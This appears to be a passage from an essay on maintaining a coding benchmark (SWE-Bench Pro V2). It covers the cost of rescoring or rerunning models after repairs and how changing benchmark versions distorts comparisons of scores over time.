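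The cost of re-evaluating models after a repair depends on what changed. If only the tests changed, maintainers can rescore saved solutions, even those from a model that its developer has since withdrawn. If the instructions changed, models have to attempt the task again. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude models running in Claude Code cost an average of $2.90 per task, so one run through all 642 tasks costs about $1,900. Rerunning a few reference systems at that price is affordable, but rerunning a whole leaderboard after every small correction is expensive. Maintainers can reduce the cost by grouping repairs into occasional releases, as long as they publish a list of known defects in the meantime.

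Keeping a flawed version unchanged only partly preserves comparability, because the flaws may not affect all models equally. A model that has memorized the original fixes, for example, has an advantage on unfair tasks. The repaired version is therefore a better guide for choosing between current models. Changing versions does more harm when the goal is to measure progress over time. Someone who compares the 80.3% from July with the 99.4% from October could conclude that models had eliminated nearly all their failures in three months, although some of those failures were correct solutions that the old version had rejected.
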